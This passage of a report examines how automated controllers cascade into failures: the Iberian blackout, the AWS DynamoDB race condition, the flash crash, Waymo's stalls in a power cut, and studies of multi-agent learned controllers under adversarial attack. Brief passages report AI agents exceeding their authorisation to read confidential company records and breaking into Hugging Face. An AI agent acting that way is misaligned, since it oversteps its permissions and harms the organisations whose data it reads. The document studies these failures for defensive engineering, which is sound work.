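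Roozbehani and colleagues prove that the market settles if the ratio stays below 1 at every price. Their upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − ratio), so it is five times higher at 0.9 than at 0.5. A market can also be stable with a ratio above 1. One of their example markets has a maximum ratio of 2 and is stable because part of the demand does not respond to price.

They also simulated 24 hours with a new price every five minutes and an average demand of about 4 gigawatts. When they cut the demand that ignores prices to 7.5 per cent of its usual level and let price-sensitive consumers make up the rest, the market was 51 times as volatile as one without real-time pricing. When they kept 70 per cent of that demand and used different cost curves, it was 2.3 times as volatile. A few price-sensitive consumers therefore do little harm. Better forecasting did not help much, since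 no weighted average of past demand could stabilise a market with a ratio above 1.05 from every starting point. The model ignores line congestion and generator limits, so these figures show a tendency, not a forecast for any real market. Still, Roozbehani and colleagues expect storage and automated demand control to raise consumers' elasticity, and agents that shift car charging to the cheapest five minutes would have that effect.

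Engineers can reduce over-correction with smaller shares, random delays or *ramp limits*, which cap how fast each controller may change its output. The next table shows how many steps it takes for the 100-megawatt shortfall to stay within 10 megawatts of zero when readings are one step old. It covers ten controllers, then the five that remain after the others drop out.

| Remedy | Ten working | Five left |
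|---|---|---|
| None (share 0.15) | never, the swings grow | 18 |
| Smaller shares (0.03) | 5 | 13 |
| Random delays (share 0.15, each controller acts in one step out of five) | 5 on average | 13 on average |
| Ramp limit (share 0.15, at most 2 megawatts per step each) | never, a steady swing of 20 megawatts | 10 |

Giving each controller a smaller share of the correction is safe, but the group becomes slow when it loses members. The survivors could raise their shares to compensate, but a silent neighbour may still be working and have lost only its radio. Suppose ten controllers with a total gain of 0.6 split into two groups of five that can't communicate, and each group doubles its shares to make up for the other. All ten are still acting, so the total gain is 1.2 and the swings grow.

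Random delays have the same average effect as smaller shares, with some variation, but they depend on each controller drawing its random number independently. If all ten controllers drew the same number, they would act together in one step out of five, each time with a gain of 1.5. Language-model agents may also synchronize for reasons that are hard to foresee. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* that groups of GPT agents synchronized when they received numerical summaries of the others' positions, but not when they received histograms. Claude agents showed the reverse at the stronger of two settings.

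A ramp limit keeps the swings from growing but does not remove their cause, so the full group in the table never settles. With half its members gone, the group can correct only 10 megawatts per step instead of 20. Roozbehani and colleagues expect a limit on how fast consumers change their use to calm a market. They contrast this with earlier work by Cho and Meyn, who traced volatility to limits on how fast producers can change their output. A ramp limit therefore has to slow the side that overreacts.

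### Passing on the load

A cascade can happen even when protection works as designed. Suppose four power lines, A to D, together carry 300 megawatts. Whenever a line fails, its load is split equally among the lines still working, so if A fails, B, C and D each take a third of its load.

| Line | Load before (MW) | Load after A fails (MW) | Limit with 30% spare capacity (MW) | Limit with 60% spare capacity (MW) |
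|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 78 | 96 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 52 | 64 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 104 | 128 |
| D | 120 | 140 | 156 | 192 |

With 30 per cent spare capacity, B is now overloaded, and its relay disconnects it before it overheats. B's 60 megawatts move to C and D, which rise to 130 and 170. Both are over their limits, so their relays disconnect them too, and all 300 megawatts are lost. With 60 per cent, every line stays within its limit and only A fails. The failure spreads beyond A when spare capacity is below 50 per cent.

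At 30 per cent, the three remaining lines could have carried 312 megawatts between them, enough for the whole load, but too much of it fell on B. Cutting 24 megawatts of demand as soon as A failed would have brought B down to its limit of 52, if the relief had spread equally, and kept the other 276 megawatts flowing. B's relay cannot calculate this because it measures only its own line. Overloads may also occur far from the line that failed, as they did in the simulations of *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015), and a controller that monitored only its neighbours would miss them.

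Each failure that a network survives uses up some of its spare capacity. With 60 per cent spare capacity, the loss of A leaves B carrying 60 megawatts out of a possible 64. If a storm then takes out B, the load on C rises to 130 megawatts, above its limit of 128, and C disconnects, leaving D to carry all 300. An operator or optimising agent that treats the spare 60 per cent as waste and sends more power down the lines makes the first failure as dangerous as the second.

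How much spare capacity a large network needs depends on how unevenly it spreads its load. Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, gave every node spare capacity equal to a fixed fraction of its initial load. They removed a single node, rerouted the traffic along the shortest remaining paths, removed any overloaded nodes, and repeated the last two steps until no more nodes failed. A network of 5,000 nodes with exactly three links each did not collapse even with 5 per cent spare capacity. In networks of about the same size where a few nodes had very many links, losing one heavily loaded node disabled or cut off more than 3,000 others, with 20 per cent spare capacity.

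They also ran the model on a 4,941-node map of the western United States grid. Losing a random node did not cause a large cascade, but losing one heavily loaded node left less than half the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load. Electricity does not follow shortest paths, so this is not an estimate of how the real grid would behave.

Random failures can cause a cascade when spare capacity is very small. *A model for cascading failures in complex networks* removes one random node from a network of 2,000. With 1 per cent spare capacity, the network loses 40 per cent of its efficiency. Below a critical amount of spare capacity, the whole system collapses.

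## Incident reports: automated systems that brought each other down

Engineers have reconstructed how automated systems disabled one another on the Spanish power grid, in Amazon's cloud and in an American futures market. All three cases involved conventional automation that followed rules written by people. They show how interacting controllers fail, but not how often AI agents will, partly because nobody publishes a count of the days when the same controllers worked together without failing. In a fourth case, self-driving taxis, which rely on learned systems, held up traffic during a power cut.

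### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. Digital Substation (2026) puts the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal. Restoring power took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, appointed a panel of 49 experts to investigate. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the Spanish and Portuguese operators had members on the panel, but experts from two unaffected operators led it. The panel's 472-page final report came out in March 2026. In a briefing on the report, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel calls the blackout the first in Europe to result from overvoltage.

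Voltage on a grid depends on *reactive power*, a part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth without doing any work. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a long line absorbs reactive power on balance when heavily loaded and supplies it when lightly loaded. Reducing the power flowing through these lines therefore raises the voltage.

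Conventional power stations can counter a voltage rise by continuously adjusting their reactive power, but only ten were doing so that day, few of them in the south. Wind and solar plants could do the same with their electronics, but Spanish rules had them run at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in constant proportion to the power they generate. When their output drops, their absorption drops too, even if the voltage is already too high. Spain also had shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but its operators switched them by hand.

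The sequence began half an hour before the collapse with two oscillations. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage in Iberia swung about 0.6 times a second, and from 12:19 to 12:22 a slower oscillation occurred between Iberia and eastern Europe. The panel linked the first oscillation to power electronics in southern Spain. Bialek blames the faulty controls of a single solar plant. Agora Energiewende, a German think tank, describes a feedback loop between the control systems of many devices, each making the others worse. If Agora is right, the blackout involved a group failure at its start as well as at its end.

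Following their common protocol, grid operators in France and Spain cut Spain's exports to France, changed the operating mode of the direct-current link between the two countries, and reconnected lines inside Spain, ten of them by Bialek's count. The oscillations stopped, but each line now carried less power, so the voltage rose. The operators had also switched off some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

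The voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was still below the usual European limit of 420 kilovolts, and nothing yet looked like an emergency. The table covers the next minute and a half. Its times come from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), except the time of the final collapse, which comes from Digital Substation.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller ones reduce output or disconnect, which removes another 208 MW. Local networks draw 317 MW more, partly because rooftop solar panels switch themselves off. |
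| 12:32:57 | A relay disconnects a transformer near Granada and the 355 MW of generation behind it. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW). |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect (928 MW). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Automatic equipment starts to cut off customers. |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | Relays open the line to Morocco, then the alternating-current lines to France. |
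| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects. |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete. |

The plants that cut their output in the first minute were running at a fixed power factor, so they also absorbed less reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, estimate the loss at about 100 MVAr. When the Granada transformer then disconnected, another 165 MVAr of absorption was lost. The transformer's relay acted on its low-side voltage. The high side, which grid control rooms monitor, was at 417.9 kilovolts, still below the limit.

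### Why each trip protected a plant and harmed the grid

Too much voltage can destroy a plant's equipment, so the relay did its job for the owner by disconnecting the plant. But this raised the voltage for everyone else in two ways: the plant stopped absorbing reactive power, and the lines that had carried its output now carried less power. The next relay measured a higher voltage, although nothing had changed at its own plant, and disconnected that plant too. The disconnections spread in this way through five provinces.

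In the simplified cascade of lines A to D, each failed line's load shifted to the remaining lines. Similarly, when a plant in Spain disconnected, the remaining plants had to do more to hold the voltage down. Each plant's relay, like the relay on line B, measured conditions at only one place.

Then the emergency system made things worse. When a grid loses generation, its frequency falls below 50 cycles per second. If it falls far enough, automatic equipment cuts off blocks of customers so that demand matches supply again. This is the standard remedy for a power shortage, and the panel confirmed that it worked as designed. But cutting off customers also takes more load off the lines and removes motors that absorb reactive power. The voltage rose again, Bialek explains, and more plants tripped.

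By then Spain and Portugal had lost *synchronism*. Generators on a connected grid turn in step, and when one region falls out of step with its neighbours, relays open the lines between them. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the resistance to changes in speed that heavy spinning machinery provides, would not have prevented the loss of synchronism. Some commentators had argued that Spain needed more inertia. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

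Some relays disconnected plants earlier than the rules allowed, and Digital Substation counts at least ten such trips. Some owners had set thresholds below the legal minimum, some relays tripped without any delay, and others measured the voltage far from the point where the plant joined the grid. Even full compliance would have left little margin, because Spain occasionally let its 400-kilovolt grid reach 435 kilovolts, and plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age.

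The missing delays matter because a voltage spike may pass by itself. Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha (2026), in *The Race between Protection and Control*, simulated such spikes on four test grids. On the smallest, disconnecting a large consumer pushed the voltage at one plant over its relay's threshold. The relay was set to wait 0.16 seconds before tripping. When nothing else responded, it tripped, and nine more plants then disconnected. When nearby plants absorbed an extra 48 MVAr, the relay reset 28 milliseconds before the delay ended, and no plant disconnected.

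Albustami and colleagues examined 549 combinations of a relay and a disturbance across four grids. When the relays waited a full second before tripping, 255 of these needed no intervention because the voltage came back down in time. When the relays tripped within 20 milliseconds, some plants could not be saved because no control acts that fast. The researchers deliberately gave their grids thin margins, so the figures show how the mechanism works, not how common it is. They also assumed that a relay resets at the same voltage at which it starts counting. If it resets 2 per cent lower, as some relays do, the need for reserves can change as much as it does when the delay changes.

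In Albustami and Taha's model, a person takes about 30 seconds to switch a reactor. They report that in the real event, the panel judged manual control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

The panel recommends more automation. It asks plants to adjust reactive power to the voltage wherever possible, and grid operators to automate their reactors and check relay settings. It also asks for emergency schemes that respond to fast voltage changes as well as to low frequency. These recommendations are voluntary but should help, since a plant that absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises counteracts the cascade. But many plants correcting the same voltage could overshoot, as in the model of gain and delay.

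### The Amazon cloud outage of October 2025

The Spanish plants had many owners, and most could see little of what the others were doing. In the Amazon Web Services outage of 19 and 20 October 2025, one company had written all the software.

DynamoDB is an Amazon database that many other services depend on, including Amazon's own. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the addresses of working machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes two kinds of program that keep them current. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, and regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers should receive traffic. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, carry out the plans. They work independently so that if one fails, the others can continue.

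Before starting on a plan, an Enactor checked once that the plan was newer than the one in force, then worked through the records one by one. On the night of 19 October, one Enactor was unusually slow. The plan numbers here are invented, but the order of events follows Amazon's account.

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99, the one in force, and starts to apply it. Other updates keep blocking it, so it has to retry.
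2. The Planner meanwhile writes plans 101 to 150.
3. Enactor B picks up plan 150 and quickly applies it to every record.
4. B starts a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 150.
5. A reaches DynamoDB's main record for the region and replaces plan 150 with plan 100. Its check is long out of date.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 100, and every address in the main record disappears with it.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got no address. Deleting the active plan had left the record in a state that no Enactor could update, so people had to correct it by hand.

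Programmers call this a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when events happen in a particular order. Yan Cui, a software engineer quoted in InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System*, calls the DNS failure the first symptom and the race its cause. Both Enactors followed their rules, but each broke the assumption behind the other's rule. Applying a plan if it is newer is safe as long as nothing changes between the check and the action, and deleting old plans is safe as long as they are not in use.

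This was miscoordination, and none of the Enactors was faulty in the usual sense, though one was slow. The proofs about agreement without a limit on delay cover this situation, in which a group moves on without a silent member that later acts. Amazon had made the Enactors independent for reliability, but a single Enactor working through the plans in order could not have replaced a newer plan with an older one. The usual remedy keeps the Enactors independent and makes the check part of the write, so that the record rejects any plan older than the one it holds.

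Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., but the disruption lasted another twelve hours because other automated systems had reacted to the outage. The virtual servers Amazon rents out run on physical machines. A manager program holds a *lease* on each machine and must check in with it every few minutes, using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, the leases ran out, and a machine without a lease cannot start new virtual servers.

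When DynamoDB came back, the managers tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. The attempts took so long that they expired, and each expired attempt added work to the queue. Suppose that a manager can complete 1,000 renewals a minute, that it works on all waiting machines at once, and that an attempt expires after five minutes. With 3,000 machines waiting, it would finish in three minutes. With 20,000, every attempt would need twenty minutes, so all of them would expire. Letting in 3,000 at a time would clear the queue in twenty minutes. Amazon's engineers had no written procedure for this but did something similar. At 4:14 a.m. they restricted incoming work and began restarting managers selectively, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 every machine had a lease.

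The backlog then moved to the program that sends new virtual servers their network settings. Servers started up without a working connection, and the system that checks the health of the load balancers began using some of them before their connections worked. Its checks alternately failed and passed even though the load balancers and the servers behind them were sound, so it repeatedly removed equipment from the DNS records and put it back. The extra work slowed the checking system, and the delays set off an automatic failover that withdrew capacity from whole groups of data centres, leaving some customers with too little for their traffic.

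At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic failover, and the connection errors ended. The failover was there to protect customers from broken equipment, as the relay near Granada was there to protect a transformer, but both removed capacity that the rest of the system needed.

A smaller fault that night illustrates Byzantine failure. Amazon had designed its customer support site to bypass a program that supplies account data if that program stopped answering. The program instead sent invalid answers, so the bypass did not take effect and the site locked out legitimate users.

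Amazon switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race and add protection against applying wrong plans. It also announced a cap on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail, a test of how the lease managers recover, and a limit on incoming work based on queue length. Like a ramp limit, the cap will contain the damage from a wrong health check but not prevent it.

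### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Automated traders in financial markets compete, so a joint failure is harder to call miscoordination, but the feedback loop is as clear as any on a power grid. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices, already down about 4 per cent, fell another 5 or 6 per cent within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint report on the crash that September.

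According to the regulators, a large investment fund used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the first contracts and soon began to resell them, mostly to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster.

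Under a rule like that, the program's own sales can cause it to sell more. If each contract sold leads to more than about ten further trades within the minute, the program will sell more than one new contract for every old one, since 9 per cent of those eleven trades is almost exactly one. Real volume also includes trades that have nothing to do with the program, so this is a rough guide.

The exchange's safeguard then paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to rise. The pause stopped every participant at once, which no single trader could have done. An electricity grid has no equivalent. In individual shares, firms' safeguards did more harm. Many firms' systems stopped trading when price movements became too unusual, which was prudent for each firm but left almost nobody willing to buy. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per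 cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some of them at a cent a share. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

### Waymo's cars in a power cut

This is the only one of the four cases that involves learned systems. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Driverless taxis operated by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in the road, and some blocked junctions.

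Waymo said in a statement a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they had crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes ask the company's staff for confirmation before they proceed, and with so many lights out, these requests arrived in a burst and created a backlog. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, had cars pull over, and brought them back to their depots in waves.

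By this account, the cars handled most of the junctions, and the weak point was their shared queue for help, which behaved like the queue of Amazon's lease managers except that people were answering. Cars running the same software in the same blackout are likely to become uncertain together, so an arrangement that works when a few ask for help can break down when they all do. Utilities that have a person approve every recommendation from an agent depend on the same arrangement. A person who can easily answer one question a day from each of thirty agents would struggle if all thirty asked in the first minute of a storm.

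Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early on as a precaution and had not yet adjusted them to the size of its fleet. So the immediate cause may have been a rule that engineers added to the learned system, rather than the learned system itself. The company's remedies were to tell cars about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, revise its emergency plans, and train more emergency crews. This account comes from Waymo alone, and its statement did not include logs that would let outsiders check how many cars stalled, for how long, or whether any stopped for other reasons.

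### Near misses and hindsight

These reports cover only visible failures. AWS promises a public summary only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, and it has listed 18 since 2011. If Enactor A had written its old plan slightly earlier, Enactor B would have overwritten it with the new one, and customers would probably never have heard of the race.

Europe's grid operators share a scale for classifying incidents, and it has similar gaps. The final report on the 2025 blackout, excerpted on a legal blog in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that the voltage in Spain stayed more than 10 per cent above nominal for 16 seconds. The scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it excludes the overvoltage that brought down the Spanish and Portuguese grids. The oscillations did not register on the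 scale either.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that overvoltage protection in Spain had often disconnected plants and customers before the incident. The panel now wants grid operators to examine unexpected trips on ordinary days, which would provide data on near misses.

Nobody can say how dangerous a given weakness is without data on how often it was present and caused no collapse. Spanish wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor on many days without a blackout. The race condition in Amazon's software had an unknown number of chances to occur and, as far as the public record shows, occurred once. Roman Siewko, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, calculates that the service was available 99.95 per cent of the time over five years, even with the October outage included. An investigator who works backwards from a collapse will always find several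 weaknesses, and most of them will also be present in systems that have never collapsed.

Even the longest of these reports, on the Iberian blackout, is incomplete. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* (2025), when the panel published its account of the facts in October 2025, it still lacked information from Spanish companies and did not know why most of the plants in the last group had tripped. The final report filled some of these gaps, but pv magazine writes that some owners had kept no fault records, so the cause of some disconnections remains unknown. This matters because explaining a cascade requires knowing which trip led to which.

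Those who explain a failure may also have a stake in the explanation. Iberdrola and Endesa, two large Spanish power companies, paid for EPRI's review, which drew on the October account and on data from EPRI's own clients. In it, EPRI points to more than a hundred manual switching actions that morning and questions whether enough conventional generators were running. ENTSO-E's panel also faulted the generators, some of which had delivered less reactive power than the grid operator asked for. The operator, Red Eléctrica, had a member on the panel and denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. In April 2026 the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against both sides. The accounts largely agree on the physical sequence but differ on which part of it to call the cause.

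The official explanation can also change. The regulators' report on the flash crash centred on the fund's selling program. In 2015 American authorities charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from home near London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. The report does not name him. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation, though how much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

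Some of the evidence does not depend on hindsight. UKERC notes that Red Eléctrica had already identified the lack of voltage control from wind and solar plants and was waiting for the regulator to approve new rules. The panel also tested its explanation by simulating the event with more inertia or more reactive power.

In November 2026, failures hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the internal network of the National Security Agency within days of each other, and public explanations came before any incident reports. Nikesh Arora, head of the security company Palo Alto Networks, wrote that the week's events were "not a coincidence" and that AI was making life easier for hackers, according to Business Standard. Markwayne Mullin, the US Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry suspected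 superintelligence, as IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports, though he also called the incidents unrelated and said he was 98 per cent sure that they were not cyberattacks. The idea had some precedent, since OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

The organisations gave separate explanations. The FAA's trouble followed the installation of a router, JPMorgan found a software bug, and the National Security Agency cited scheduled maintenance. Officials found no evidence of a link between the failures. Such a coincidence is less unlikely than it seems. If large organisations averaged one outage a week that made international news, and the outages were independent, four or more would fall in the same week about 2 per cent of the time, or roughly once a year.

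However, these were early statements by the organisations concerned, not investigations. Press reports differ even on the cause of Microsoft's outage of 12 November, which lasted about a day and kept British hospital staff from their e-mail. IBTimes UK reports a shortage of network capacity, while Business Standard reports faults in the company's e-mail servers. Both explanations could be true, but these reports aren't enough to tell.

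Victims of an incident may also not know that an AI agent was involved. India's computer emergency team described cases in which AI agents exceeded their authorisation during research and evaluation and read companies' confidential records. The companies learned of this only because the AI providers told them. If an agent had instead changed a setting that led to an outage weeks later, the company's engineers would have found the wrong setting and might well have blamed a technician in their report.

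## Simulations of power, traffic and radio networks under stress

In a simulator, researchers can cause the same breakdown thousands of times and change one detail each time. They can also test learned controllers, which have rarely appeared in incident reports so far. But a simulated network contains only the problems its programmers thought of.

### How a group learns from a shared reward

In *PowerNet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained controllers for a microgrid, a small grid that can run on its own when the main grid is down. Each generator has an agent that picks one of ten voltage settings. A simulator then works out the resulting voltages and scores each agent. If v is the generator's voltage divided by its target, the agent scores 0.05 − |1 − v| when v is between 0.95 and 1.05, −10 when v is below 0.8 or above 1.25, and −|1 − v| otherwise. So a voltage 2 per cent too high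 scores 0.03, one 8 per cent too high scores −0.08, and one 30 per cent too high scores −10.

To make the agents cooperate, the training procedure adds other agents' points to each agent's reward. Suppose six agents share one total. Five hold their voltage within 1 per cent and earn 0.04 each, but the sixth lets its voltage collapse. All six receive the total of −9.8, so the five that did well are penalised for the sixth's failure. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by giving less weight to the points of distant agents, which a generator can hardly influence.

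In operation, each agent has only its own readings and coded messages from its neighbours. The agents develop the code during training, so engineers cannot simply read it. Each message describes the neighbour's state one step earlier. In the simple model of over-correction, a one-step delay halved the maximum total gain at which a group stays stable.

### A large test of cooperative controllers

A group trained this way has learned to do well under its training conditions. In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested such groups under worse conditions on 18 simulated tasks. Twelve involve robot hands or small drones, and the other six involve infrastructure.

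| Task | Agents | What the agents control |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights | 25 junctions in a 5 × 5 grid | Green and red times |
| Cars catching up | 8 cars | Speed, to close the gap to a leader |
| Cars slowing down | 7 cars behind a leader | Speed, to brake safely |
| Small power network | 6 solar inverters, 32 loads in 4 zones | Reactive power |
| Medium power network | 22 solar inverters, 84 loads in 9 zones | Reactive power |
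| Large power network | 38 solar inverters, 337 loads in 22 zones | Reactive power |

An inverter connects solar panels to the grid. The voltage agents adjust reactive power to hold the voltage steady, which is roughly what the Iberian blackout panel wants real plants to do. Each agent sees only its own zone, although every zone's voltage depends on the other zones.

The traffic tasks are less realistic. The simulator includes a map of 28 junctions in Monaco, but Li and colleagues left it out because its traffic lights differ in what they can observe and do. The grid of lights they kept is artificial.

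The trained groups faced 13 kinds of disturbance. In six, agents receive false readings. The errors are random, calculated to mislead the agent as much as possible at that moment, or produced by an attacker trained against the group. Each type of error has one version that affects all agents slightly and another that affects one agent more strongly. Six more disturbances interfere with the agents' actions in the same ways. Usually, either every agent has a 10 per cent chance of doing something other than it intended, or a single agent has a 20 per cent chance. For the attacker that takes over one agent's actions, the appendix gives 100 per cent, which makes this test the closest to a Byzantine agent. The last disturbance changes the surroundings, for example by varying solar output between 70 and 130 per cent of normal. The group's score on this test is its worst result in 50 trials.

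Li and colleagues give each group three scores. Cooperation is its total reward without a disturbance, and robustness is its total reward while the disturbance lasts. For resilience, they stop the disturbance, start a new run from the state it left behind, and add up the reward from there.

Two drone examples show why robustness and resilience are measured separately. One pair of drones, given false readings, got close to their targets but could not hold their positions, then managed well once the readings were correct again. Another pair coped with extra obstacles. But when the obstacles were gone and the drones started from where the disturbance had left them, close to the target, they accelerated too hard and overshot because they had learned to fly in from further away. A controller trained only on ordinary days could similarly overreact to a half-restored grid.

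The study trained 3,060 groups of agents, one for each combination of 18 tasks, 34 versions of the training set-up and five random starting points. Each group received 27 scores, one for cooperation and 13 each for robustness and resilience. The study counts each score as an experiment, for a total of 82,620. The work took about 230,000 GPU hours, or 26 years on a single GPU.

### Good performance on a normal day

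Groups that cooperated better also tended to be more robust and more resilient, but mainly under mild disturbances. For each disturbance, Li and colleagues calculated how well a group's normal score predicted its disturbed score. The prediction got worse almost in proportion to the damage the disturbance did, with a strength of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience, where 1 would be an exact straight line. So a utility that picks the controller with the best results on normal days will probably get one that also handles a noisy sensor, but those results are a much weaker guide to how it will handle a serious fault.

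Li and colleagues found that the pattern was weak for disturbed actions (0.37 for robustness) until they left out MADDPG, one of the three training methods they compared. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training, and they think this is why its agents cope better with disturbed actions. Agents trained with the other two methods, MAPPO and HAPPO, cope better with false readings.

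In 9 of the 18 tasks, changing one training setting, such as the learning speed, had a larger effect than changing the training method. On the most sensitive tasks, a single change could shift the cooperation score by 190 per cent and the robustness score by 1,123 per cent, where 100 per cent is roughly the group's entire gain from training with the default settings. Two suppliers could therefore sell controllers trained with the same method that behave very differently in a storm.

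Robustness can also change after normal performance has levelled off, so engineers who track only normal performance would miss the change. When Li and colleagues kept the version with the best combined score instead of the last one, robustness improved by about 14 per cent, but cooperation by only 3 per cent.

Choosing the best settings for each task raised cooperation by 53 per cent, robustness by 35 per cent and resilience by 60 per cent. These gains are probably overstated, because the researchers chose the settings using the same scores they reported. Few settings were best for every task. For example, agents did better giving little weight to the distant future in the voltage tasks, which last about 200 steps, but needed to look further ahead in the traffic tasks, which last about 1,000.

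### Protection against one fault may not cover another

A group of agents that withstood one kind of disturbance often failed under another. Scores under different kinds of false readings tended to rise and fall together, as did scores under different kinds of disturbed actions. Scores were much less closely linked across the three categories of readings, actions and surroundings. Li and colleagues call these categories "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that correlations between them are lower than within each.

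They found a similar gap between disturbances that affect every agent a little and those that affect one agent a lot, though the statistical evidence for it is weaker. They use it to explain why M3DDPG, an earlier method that trains agents to withstand small disturbances to the whole group, produces agents that fail when one member is badly disturbed. For a water company, a test with slightly noisy sensors at every pumping station is therefore a poor guide to what happens when an intruder takes over one station.

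None of the study's 13 disturbances removes an agent or cuts the links between agents, which are among the stresses that matter most in infrastructure. The disturbances come in fixed sizes, so the results do not show how large a fault a group can take before it breaks down. All three training methods are *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the agents' policies directly, and other methods may behave differently. Two-thirds of the tasks involve robots and every task counts equally, so the averages describe robot hands and drones more than traffic lights and inverters.

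### When every agent runs the same policy

Developers often train a single policy and give every agent a copy, so that the agents can learn from one another's experience. On average across all tasks, sharing a policy lowered cooperation, robustness and resilience. Li and colleagues suggest that this is partly because agents in different places need different behaviour. They also suggest that sharing a policy builds in the assumption that the other agents will act the same way, so the policy performs badly when a disturbance changes what they do. Copies of one policy are also likely to make the same mistake at the same time, which undermines the assumption that faults are independent.

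The results for traffic are less clear. In the main text, Li and colleagues list traffic alongside voltage control as a domain where a shared policy hurts. In the appendix, they report that a shared policy helped in traffic when combined with other well-chosen settings, and they recommend it for groups of similar agents. Both findings could be true, since the effect of a shared policy can depend on the other settings. But the traffic tasks contained only similar agents, because the researchers left out the Monaco task. In a real city, a quiet crossroads may be next to a five-way junction with a tram line, so the appendix result does not show that a city should run one policy at every light.

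### Training against an attacker

Developers can add serious faults to a controller's training if ordinary training does not prepare it for them. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) did this in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, using controllers that had done well in a competition to run a simulated power grid. Each controller runs the whole grid alone, mainly by changing how lines connect at substations, so these results concern single agents rather than teams.

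The researchers trained an attacker and rewarded it for lowering the controller's score. It could disconnect one line at a time, at most once every 50 steps, or about four hours of simulated time. It could target only about a sixth of the lines, which excluded any whose loss caused an immediate blackout. One competition winner ran a grid of 36 substations for the full three days without attacks, but lasted 35 minutes on average under attack.

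They then retrained a second winner, from the Korean university KAIST, with an attacker present. The table shows how many of the 72 possible hours it kept the grid running.

| Extra training | No attack | Random lines cut | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 5 | 4 |
| With random lines cut | 62 | 9 | 2 |
| With the learned attacker | 72 | 26 | 28 |

The first row is worrying even without an attacker, because the controller lasted about five hours when lines failed at random. Grid operators normally plan to withstand the loss of any single line without a blackout. Training with random failures helped slightly against random failures but not against the learned attacker. Training with the learned attacker helped against both and also improved normal operation, though the grid still blacked out within about a day under attack. The attacker was not retrained against the improved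 controller, so a newly trained attacker might find other weak lines.

An attacker trained on one controller could also bring down others on the same grid, because some lines are critical whichever controller is running it. Keeping a controller's code secret therefore gives little protection.

Pan and colleagues also compared the KAIST controller with one from Nanyang that had finished third. On a scale where 0 is the score for doing nothing and 100 is the best possible, the KAIST controller scored 48 in normal operation and the Nanyang controller scored 3. Under an attacker trained on a third controller, KAIST's score fell to −23 and Nanyang's only to −7. The KAIST controller still delayed the blackout slightly longer, so which is more robust depends on the measure.

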